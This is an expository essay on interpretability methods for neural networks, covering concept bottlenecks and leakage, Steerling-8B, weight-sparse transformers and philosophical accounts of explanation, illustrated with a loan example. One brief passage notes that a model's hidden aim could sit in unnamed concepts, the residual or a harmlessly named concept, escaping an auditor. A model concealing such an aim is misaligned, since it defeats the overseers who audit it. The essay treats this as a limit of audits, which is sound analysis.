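Researchers could show that a language model's account of itself is faithful by showing that it predicts the effects of interventions better than an outside observer could from the model's behaviour alone. Suppose a lender replaces its small network with a language model, which refuses an applicant and cites her late payments as the reason. An observer fits a surrogate to a record of 1,000 past decisions. Researchers then use the surrogate and the model's account to predict what will happen when they change the application or overwrite some of the model's activations. If the surrogate is right 85% of the time and the model's account 93%, the account must contain something about the model's workings that the record didn't reveal. If both are right 85% of the time, the account may still be true, but the lender has no more reason to trust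 it than the surrogate.

The interventions should also change internal values, because changing only the applications can't distinguish networks that reach the same answers in different ways, such as those that use the clock and pizza algorithms.

The closest published comparisons involve behaviour without such internal changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews two of them and calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, although both had the same data about that behaviour. In the other, Song and colleagues compared models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to them. A model's own judgements matched its probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

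## Training a network so that it can be explained

Surrogates, attribution scores, circuits and a model's account of itself all describe a network that engineers trained only to predict well. Madsen and colleagues, who built a language model at the company Guide Labs, see this as the common cause of these methods' failures. Ordinary training rewards only accurate outputs, so researchers who examine a network afterwards may find that it lacks internal parts that match human concepts, doesn't react sensibly when some of the input is missing, or writes reasoning that doesn't match its computation.

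Networks sometimes develop orderly parts on their own, as the ones that added numbers on a circle did, but engineers can't count on it. They can instead make the explanation part of the training objective. Sparse trees and additive models already do this for tabular data. Models that small are too weak for language, so researchers have to build the structure into a large network.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

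A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, turns an input x into values for a list of concepts c that people have chosen, and then computes the output y from those values alone:

x → c → y

Each training example needs labels for the concepts as well as the correct output, and training reduces the errors in both. If the second step is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each concept contributed to the output.

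Suppose a lender trains such a network to read bank statements, with "pays late" as its only concept. The network computes a value p between 0 and 1 and grants a loan if the score is above zero:

score = 1.7 − 2p

A woman with a p of 0.9 scores −0.1, and the lender can tell her that she lost 1.8 points for late payments. If the network has misread her statements, a clerk can change p to 0, and she gets the loan.

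But p can carry information besides whether someone pays late. Suppose late payers in one town default more often than late payers in another. The network can improve its predictions by giving them a p of 0.9 in the first town and 0.8 in the second. Both values correctly mark people as late payers, but the first group scores −0.1 and the second 0.1, so whether a late payer gets the loan depends on where they live. Researchers call this concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Changing p still changes the score exactly as the formula predicts, but the label is misleading, and measuring how accurately the network recognises late payers wouldn't reveal the problem.

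Koh and colleagues dealt with leakage by training the two steps separately and giving the second one the true concept labels, so errors in the final prediction can't add extra information to the concepts. However, the model can't use any information that the list of concepts omits. Later versions add unlabelled concepts to capture that information, which improves accuracy but leaves part of the explanation unnamed.

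### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs applied these ideas to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring missing tokens instead of predicting the next one. During training, random tokens in the text are replaced with a mask symbol, and the model learns to fill them in. It works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the masked tokens within a block in any order. Because the model was trained on masked text, a user can measure a word's influence by masking it and running the model again.

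Guide Labs instead computes integrated gradients along a line from the mask to the word, and claims that training covered the whole path. Training seems to have covered only the two ends, because the training inputs never included a blend of half mask and half "Dallas", so masking the word completely is the safer test.

The concepts come from the training text. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and a clustering program sorted the 14 million different tags into groups. Dropping incoherent groups and merging similar ones left 33,732 concepts, which range from broad themes to tone. A smaller model then used this list to label about 11 billion passages.

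To check whether the concepts meant something to people, the team showed nine annotators the most typical words for each of 100 concepts. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison of names for 34 concepts, raters gave machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names 3.50. This is good evidence for the names, but the words came from the labelled passages, not from Steerling, so the study doesn't show what the model's own concept values represent. To test those values, the team had a language model rate how well the tokens that each concept promotes fit its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

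The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output. For each token, the transformer produces a list of numbers h. The module computes a value kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each named concept and a value uⱼ for each of about 100,000 unnamed ones, which the model develops during training. (Only the concepts with the highest values enter the sum.) Every concept has a direction, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the residual ε is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce:

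ε = h − Σ kᵢKᵢ − Σ uⱼUⱼ

The logit of an output token y is the product of h and that token's weights W_y, so it splits into three parts:

logit(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Suppose the model completes the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Texas" might have a value of 0.9 and a weight of 3 towards "Austin", which contributes 2.7. "State capitals" might add 1.0, the unnamed concepts 0.8 and the residual 0.5, for a logit of 5.0. Setting "Texas" to zero and leaving the other terms alone lowers the logit by exactly the 2.7 that "Texas" contributed, to 2.3.

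The sum is exact because the residual makes up any difference, and it would be exact even if every concept direction were random. Anthropic's error nodes make up the difference in a local replacement model in the same way. How much the concepts contribute is more important, and Guide Labs trained the model to increase their contribution. It used one penalty for wrong concept labels, another to make the unnamed concepts reproduce what the named ones leave out, and a third to discourage the two groups from carrying the same information. The team also removed the residual at random during training so that the model would rely on it less.

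To limit leakage, the team replaced the model's own values for the named concepts with the true labels. They did this every time at first, and about half the time by the end of the main training run. When the model uses its own values, the prediction error can still push extra information into a concept. None of the paper's four measures of interpretability tests for this directly. An outside tester could check whether the value for "sports" helps to predict gender among passages that are all about sports.

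### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions. The first three concern the model's behaviour, and the last two concern how people interpret it.

| Condition | Requirement | How Steerling tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantities in the explanation help to compute the output | The output layer receives the concepts |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a tolerance ξ | The last step is a sum |
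| Validity | Training has prepared the model for such interventions | Masked training text |
| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes its quantity | Concept labels in the training data |
| Coverage | The explained quantities account for at least a share ζ of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Penalties that shrink the residual |

Leakage violates the fourth condition even when the first three hold. The definition doesn't fix ξ or ζ, so a model is inherently interpretable only for a given kind of question and given thresholds.

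Steerling's early failures show why validity needs checking for each kind of intervention. Guide Labs tried to steer a late checkpoint by adding a concept's direction to the activations in earlier layers. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept came through slightly more strongly than when the team asked for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but text quality fell from 1.59 to 0.97. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength the team tried. The developers attributed these failures to the absence of such interventions during training, and they added a steering phase to the next stage.

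Steerling can also list training passages similar to an output. Madsen and colleagues point out that similarity doesn't show that a passage influenced the model. They also say that the similarity scores should reflect the model's own representation, which is guaranteed if the same encoder is used for both prediction and search. But a different model encoded Steerling's stored passages, and a small extra network translates Steerling's activations to match them, so the list depends on how good that translation is.

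The fixed list of concepts also gives different training runs a common vocabulary, which makes their explanations easier to compare. Guide Labs presents this as a response to the Rashomon effect, but two equally accurate runs could still produce explanations of the same output based on different concepts.

### What the concepts explain and what they cost

The concept module accounts for 87.6% of the size of Steerling's logits, and the residual for about 12%. The 87.6% counts the unnamed concepts as explained, although nobody has said what they mean. It also adds up sizes regardless of sign, so the residual can supply much more than 12% of a logit. If the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual 1, the module scores 90%, but the logit is 2 and the residual supplies half of it. Guide Labs tried removing the residual, which would automatically raise the score to 100%,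 but found that this reduced the model's capability too much.

To measure the performance penalty from the concepts themselves, the team trained pairs of small models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computation. For diffusion models, a tenfold increase in computation reduced the fitted loss by about 11.5% without the module and 15% with it. The developers warn that the comparison favors concept models, which would catch up as they grow if these rates held. The module makes up 89% of the parameters of a ten-million-parameter model, which holds the smallest models back, but only 4% at eight billion. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the penalty doesn't grow with size, but it doesn't show how large the penalty is for a big model.

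More computation improved the concept labels, the separation of named from unnamed concepts, the module's share of the logits, and the fit between concepts and tokens. The module's share was hard to predict, though. For Steerling, extrapolating from computation alone gave 91.5%, and extrapolating from model size and data together gave 84.4%. The actual share was 87.6%.

Steerling's average score on standard benchmarks is within about 10% of the averages of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concepts are only part of the reason for the gap, because Steerling also used less computation, the other models differ in their data and design, and Guide Labs made mistakes. For example, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from their peak during the main run, which the team attributes to masking too much of the text.

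All of these results come from the company that built the model. The most useful outside checks would be a test for leakage and a comparison with an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Steerling's concept module comes after a transformer that is as hard to read as any other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the transformer itself readable. They trained small models on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons, which discourages superposition.

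The team then looked for circuits in 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. They trained a switch for every node (a neuron or a single channel between parts of the network) that, when off, fixed the node at its average value over the training data. They then searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

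These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well. When the team switched off a circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance collapsed, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing quoted text has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, so the model outputs a matching mark.

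A circuit for closing nested lists provides better evidence, because it led to a prediction about new inputs. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and another treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets among ten tokens would average 0.2, so the model would correctly write two closing brackets. Two among 40 tokens would average 0.05, so it would wrongly write only one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

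Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses nine of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the team had to simplify that circuit by hand. Fixing the other nodes at their averages is also a lenient test. A stricter test is to fix them at values from randomly chosen texts, which was much harder to pass in early experiments.

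*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

Setting more of a network's weights to zero simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions if the total number of weights stays fixed. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both the circuits and the predictions, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. One reason is that graphics chips work fastest on unbroken blocks of numbers and gain little speed when zeros are scattered among them. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability,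 and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading models.

They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second example worked less well. A bridged model is still a surrogate for a network that was not trained to be explained, so it needs the same tests of faithfulness as any other surrogate.

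### What the sum over concepts leaves out

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a demanding test for calling a model inherently explainable. Every part, and every way the parts combine, must have an explanation that its audience can check. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use PREDICT, a model of heart-disease risk with 12 variables and three interactions, and Merry, Riddle and Warren show that it passes. They doubt that a sum of 10,000 terms would pass, even if each term were clear, because saying that all the terms add up would be "formally valid but explanatorily vacuous".

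Steerling has more than 130,000 concepts. Guide Labs shows users the ones that contributed most to a passage, which keeps the list readable, but many small contributions left off the list can together outweigh a large one. Thirty contributions of 0.1 would add up to more than "Texas" contributed. Merry and colleagues suggest combining terms into meaningful groups, and Guide Labs has sorted its concepts by a library classification that would allow this, though a user learns little from being told that a group as broad as "science" contributed 1.2.

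Merry and colleagues expect sparse networks to do better on their test, because a neuron with few connections separates out a part of the network that can be studied on its own. Even a dense network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, and so about 10^101 subsets of connections. That is too many to try, but it doesn't mean dense networks can't be explained. Nanda's team found the circle algorithm in a dense network by looking for waves in its weights.

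A more basic limit is that Steerling's sum begins with the concept values, so it doesn't show how the model got from "Dallas" to a value of 0.9 for "Texas". A model that worked out the state and a model that had memorised the whole sentence could produce the same sum. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They promise answers to specified questions and say they don't claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable.

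That isn't enough for an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden aim. The aim could be encoded in the unnamed concepts, the residual, or the computation behind a concept with a harmless name.

A refused loan applicant may not need an explanation of the transformer itself. Suppose a lender rejects her using a model like Steerling, and the concept "late payments" contributes most to the decision. The lender can mask one line of her file at a time and record how the concept's value changes, without understanding the transformer. If hiding two missed payments brings the value close to zero, she knows what counted against her. If hiding her address also lowers it, the concept probably carries information about more than late payments, a problem known as leakage.

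## What counts as an explanation of a learned system

When a neural network refuses a loan, the lender can mask lines of the application to see which ones counted against the applicant, but this doesn't show how the network used them to reach its decision. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether identifying those lines is enough to explain the refusal. Some accept a simple model of the network as an explanation, even though they know the model is false. Others want to know how the network's parts work together, or look for the explanation in how engineers trained it.

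### When a false model explains

Rudin objected that an explanation simpler than its black box must be wrong somewhere. Philosophers such as Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik have pointed out that successful science is full of idealisations, which are deliberate distortions. One example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. It assumes that gas particles don't interact, which is false of every real gas.

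The law works because the interactions hardly matter when the pressure is low and the temperature high. As Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, explains, physicists can put the interactions back as a series of corrections:

PV = nRT × (1 + B × n/V + C × (n/V)² + …)

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. The first correction is proportional to the density n/V, so it is a hundred times smaller in a gas a hundred times less dense. Sullivan adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome, and so makes it easier to see what does make a difference. At high pressure the interactions do make a difference, so physicists use another law.

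Her example of a bad idealisation is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the health institute RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms instead of highways, so the assumption had to be dropped.

According to Sullivan, the philosopher Will Fleisher defends LIME and similar methods as idealisations of the good kind, because they simplify the network and pick out the inputs that made a difference. A small change to the lender's network shows when this defence works. Suppose the score is

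score = 2 − h₁ − h₂ + 0.01 × h₁ × h₂

and someone explains it without the last term. For the refused woman, whose activations are 2 and 1, the network gives −0.98 and the simplified formula gives −1. She is refused either way, and for the same reasons. Now take a man with two late payments who spends 40% of his income on debt, so both of his activations are 1. The network gives him 0.01 and grants the loan, while the simplified formula gives 0 and would refuse him. The missing term is irrelevant to her case and decides his.

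The lender can therefore test an idealisation by checking whether the parts it omits could change the decision. But people who use post-hoc methods rarely know what those methods leave out, which is a problem for Fleisher's defence. Physicists can calculate how much the interactions between particles matter, but a LIME user typically gets a list of coefficients and perhaps a measure of fit. The woman with three credit cards wanted to know how a fourth would affect her score. LIME's line sloped downwards when the neighbourhood was wide, although a fourth card would have raised her score.

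Sullivan concludes that idealisation failure is common, both in methods that score inputs and in those that identify a change that would have reversed the decision. Her analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often these methods fail. But she is right that fidelity can't show whether a distortion is harmless. The rule that the lender refuses applicants under 30 had a fidelity of 95%, even though age had no effect on the decisions and the rule left out the variables that did.

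### How the parts produce the behaviour

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that an explanation should describe a mechanism, as explanations in biology often do. It should identify a system's working parts, what each one does, and how they together produce the system's behaviour.

Explaining a learned system takes more than attribution scores. CLIP, a model trained to match images with texts, can mistake an apple for a phone if someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on it. A saliency map that highlights the label is correct, but it doesn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which allowed them to explain the mistake and predict similar ones. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport weapons scanner with a comparable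 flaw. Ordinary testing didn't reveal the problem in CLIP, and nobody can test a scanner on every possible piece of luggage.

To find a mechanism, researchers divide a behaviour into smaller tasks (decomposition) and work out which part of the system performs each one (localisation). They may then try to rebuild the system from those parts (recomposition). Chris Olah and colleagues did all three for neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Its first filters respond to simple edges, later neurons combine these into lines, and the last ones combine lines into curves.

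To test whether the neurons were detecting particular curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves in different colours, with and without filling. The neurons responded to the curves regardless of colour or filling. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the team's description, and the new circuit responded to images much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, and it shows that the description is detailed enough to rebuild the behaviour. Similar responses alone would not show that the original network works the same way, since different algorithms, such as clock and pizza, can both add correctly. The evidence that it works the same way comes from its weights, which the team had used to write the description.

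In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also match the network's activations. A decision tree fitted to a network's outputs can reproduce them perfectly and still predict nothing about the layers in between.

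They admit that the approach rests on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that a network's computation may have no short description. He adds that researchers often can't tell whether to attribute a behaviour to single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data, whereas in mature sciences it is usually clear whether a question concerns, say, particles or cells.

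The results on the curve circuit and on the networks that add on a circle give the conjecture some support. But these results cover only the early layers of an image classifier and some very small networks, and Kästner and Crook hope to explain how a whole system works. They also accept that this takes far more time and labour than running an attribution method.

### The training recipe as the explanation

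Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a network trained on a complicated task has a short description. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found such rules for Go, and people who tried to write books setting out its principles have largely failed. Networks trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, still needed roughly 100,000 parameters after compression, and the compressed versions were no easier to understand.

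Lillicrap and Kording argue that the complexity of the world makes deep networks hard to explain in simple terms. A capable system has to store many facts that don't follow from any general principle, such as that clowns often carry balloons.

The program that defines a deep network and its training can have fewer than 100 lines. Lillicrap and Kording therefore believe that we currently understand networks best through their architecture, objective, learning rule and training data. An engineer who knows these four things can rebuild the network, adapt it to a new task and predict the effects of some changes. Someone who has only the finished weights can do little except run the network on the task it already performs.

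The data are the least compact part of the recipe. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether scientists must include all of ImageNet in their description of how vision works. Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody could grasp such a data set by hearing it read out. They claim only that we understand the process that turns the data into a network.

A more serious problem is that the recipe doesn't explain why a particular output occurred. Lillicrap and Kording admit this when they write that nobody can say how a network classifies an image as a cat or a dog. The lender used the same architecture, objective, learning rule and data for everyone, so none of these can explain why it refused the woman but gave a man a loan. Someone could use the recipe to reproduce the network and both decisions, but still wouldn't know the reason for either decision.

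The recipe can help explain why the network treats people like her as it does. If the lender retrains the network without the records from one town and she now gets the loan, those records were part of the reason for her refusal. Nobody could have learned this from the mechanism alone. But leaving out each of 10,000 past borrowers in turn takes 10,000 training runs, and the lender would have to repeat them with several random seeds, because the seed alone might change her result.

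### Predicting what training will produce

The recipe would explain much more if researchers could calculate its results without carrying it out. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of this kind is emerging and propose calling it learning mechanics.

One of its simplest cases is a network without the cut-off at zero. Suppose an input reaches an output through two weights in succession. The effective weight a is their product, and the data call for a value of s. If both weights start out small and equal, and training reduces the squared error in tiny steps, then a grows at the rate

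da/dt = 2a(s − a)

in suitable units of time. Growth is slow while a is small, speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. From a starting value of 0.001, a is halfway to s after a time of

ln(s/0.001 − 1) / (2s)

Suppose the network has to learn two separate relationships, a strong one with s = 4 and a weak one with s = 1. It has half learned the strong one after 1.04 units of time and the weak one after 3.45. If training stops after two units, the network has learned the strong relationship almost completely but only 5% of the weak one. Anyone could see from the weights that the network nearly ignores the weak relationship, but the equation explains that this happens because the network learns weaker relationships more slowly and training stopped before it could catch up.

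Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks often behave similarly, learning simple functions before complicated ones. They also note that a network's final loss, even for very large models, falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters and the amount of computation, so engineers can predict the loss before an expensive training run. Engineers can also use theory to choose a learning rate (the size of the training steps) on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

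No theory yet reliably predicts the exponents of those power laws from first principles. Simon and colleagues also list as an open question whether training generally favours functions that are simple in some precise sense, such as having low Kolmogorov complexity. If it does, we would have a reason to expect that trained networks have short descriptions.

The two papers disagree about whether a network is like a gas, which physicists can describe by its temperature and pressure without tracking single atoms. Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison is misleading for brains, because atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life. They expect much the same difficulty with trained networks. Simon and colleagues endorse the comparison and point out that one can often describe the whole population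 of neurons in a very wide network without tracking each one.

Both sides can be right because they want to explain different things. You can't tell from a network's average loss whether it will refuse a particular applicant, just as you can't tell from a gas's temperature where a particular atom is. Simon and colleagues themselves say that learning mechanics mainly concerns aggregate statistics and can't answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They hope learning mechanics will show when common assumptions in interpretability hold, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in the activations.

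Some evidence suggests that the data matter most. Image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If architecture matters this little in general, most of the explanation lies in the data, which are the hardest part of the training setup to summarise.

### From the network to the world

Scientists often study a network to understand the phenomenon it predicts. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes a set of 32 networks that forecast global weather. Their predictions were only slightly worse than those of a leading European model, although the researchers had given the networks almost no scientific knowledge about the weather.

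The philosopher Juan Durán defends a form of reliabilism, the view that a method's reliability can justify believing its results. The networks' good record can then justify a forecaster's belief that tomorrow will be warm, even if nobody knows how they work. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions, but a good record does not explain why it will be warm.

According to Beisbart, such an account requires the forecaster to have an explanation that is at least roughly correct. She must also accept it, have good reason to do so, and be able to reason with it, for instance by working out what the weather would have been if the pressure had been lower. She can get all this from a network only if it contains an explanation, and scientists typically don't know whether it does.

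Sullivan argues in a 2022 paper, which Beisbart discusses, that a model needn't be simple or transparent to help people understand a phenomenon. She thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. A network that detects a disease from signs doctors have already studied has a well-supported link, even if no one can follow its calculations. A one-line formula that predicts crime from nose shape would be transparent but lack that support.

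A case from DeGrave and colleagues (2021), cited by Oh and Jin, shows how researchers can discover that a link is bad. Networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays did well on held-out images. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the markers that show which side of the body is which. This suggested that the networks were using the markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers helped to tell the sources apart. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, where this no longer worked.

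Here an explanation suggested a hypothesis that an experiment confirmed, but the hypothesis was about the networks, not the disease. The maps showed lungs and markers in the same way, so the researchers needed some knowledge of X-rays to recognise that the markers were irrelevant. The case also complicates Sullivan's view. A model may not need to be transparent to have a good link to the world, but the researchers would have had trouble finding out what was wrong with these networks from their predictions alone.

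The formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted from a network is closer to a hypothesis about dark matter itself. They tested it only on simulated data, so astronomers would have to test it on real observations before using it to draw conclusions about the universe.

### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Oh and Jin argue that the gap between network and world would remain even if the network were perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. If a natural process added angles the way the clock algorithm does, a pizza network could still predict every result. A perfectly faithful explanation of that network would describe midpoints between pairs of points, which play no part in the natural process. A clock network would predict the results equally well, and a faithful explanation of it would also be true of the process. A scientist who knows only that her network is reliable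 and her explanation faithful can't tell whether the explanation is also true of nature.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose that in every hospital, staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that relies on the lungs and one that relies on the patient's position will make the same predictions on every available image. To tell them apart, researchers need an image of a sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones. They could edit an existing image, or look for a ward that positions everybody the same way. But they would have to know which changes to an image amount to signs of disease, or where the correlation doesn't hold, and they can't learn that from the network.

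Oh and Jin apply their conclusion to claims about mechanisms and also to counterfactual claims about what would have happened under other conditions. This seems too strong when the data come from an experiment. Suppose a lender assigns interest rates at random, and a network accurately predicts who defaults at each rate. If a faithful explanation shows that higher rates raise the predicted risk, the lender has good evidence that higher rates cause more defaults among such borrowers.

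Oh and Jin could rightly reply that the random assignment is itself evidence from outside the network. An equally accurate network trained on ordinary loans wouldn't support the conclusion, because lenders charge risky borrowers more. Even the experiment doesn't show how higher rates lead to defaults.

### What Breiman's models can establish

Breiman complained that statisticians fitted an equation to data and treated its coefficients as facts about nature. People who treat a faithful explanation of a network as a fact about the world make the same mistake.

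Suppose a network predicts faculty salaries from gender and measures of performance more accurately than the linear equation in his example, and a faithful explanation shows that it predicts lower pay for women. How much more evidence one needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Gender helps to predict pay even when the other measures are known | Predictions for people outside the training data get worse without gender |
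| Committees would offer a woman more if they took her for a man | Committees judge identical files with men's and women's names assigned at random, and offer the women less |
| They offer women less because they rate their research lower | Committees rate the women's research lower, and the gap in offers closes when they all receive the same outside rating |

The linear equation needs the same evidence, because the statisticians only assumed that its form and variables were right. Oh and Jin make a similar point about networks that engineers build to respect known causes. A faithful explanation of such a network may describe the world correctly, but the engineers put the causal structure into the network rather than discovering it there.

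A data model has an advantage where independent evidence supports its form. Physicists who have good reason to use the ideal gas law can estimate R from measurements and know what the number means. No such theory exists for faculty salaries, so the more accurate model is probably the better source of hypotheses, since an equation that predicts poorly has probably missed part of the pattern.

Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe how something might work, from how-actually explanations, which describe how it does work. Breiman's random forest for hepatitis patients gave doctors, at most, the beginnings of a how-possibly explanation. Because variables 12 and 17 carried nearly the same information, the forest couldn't show whether either affected survival. Doctors could find out with a trial that changes one variable but not the other, if a treatment can do this.
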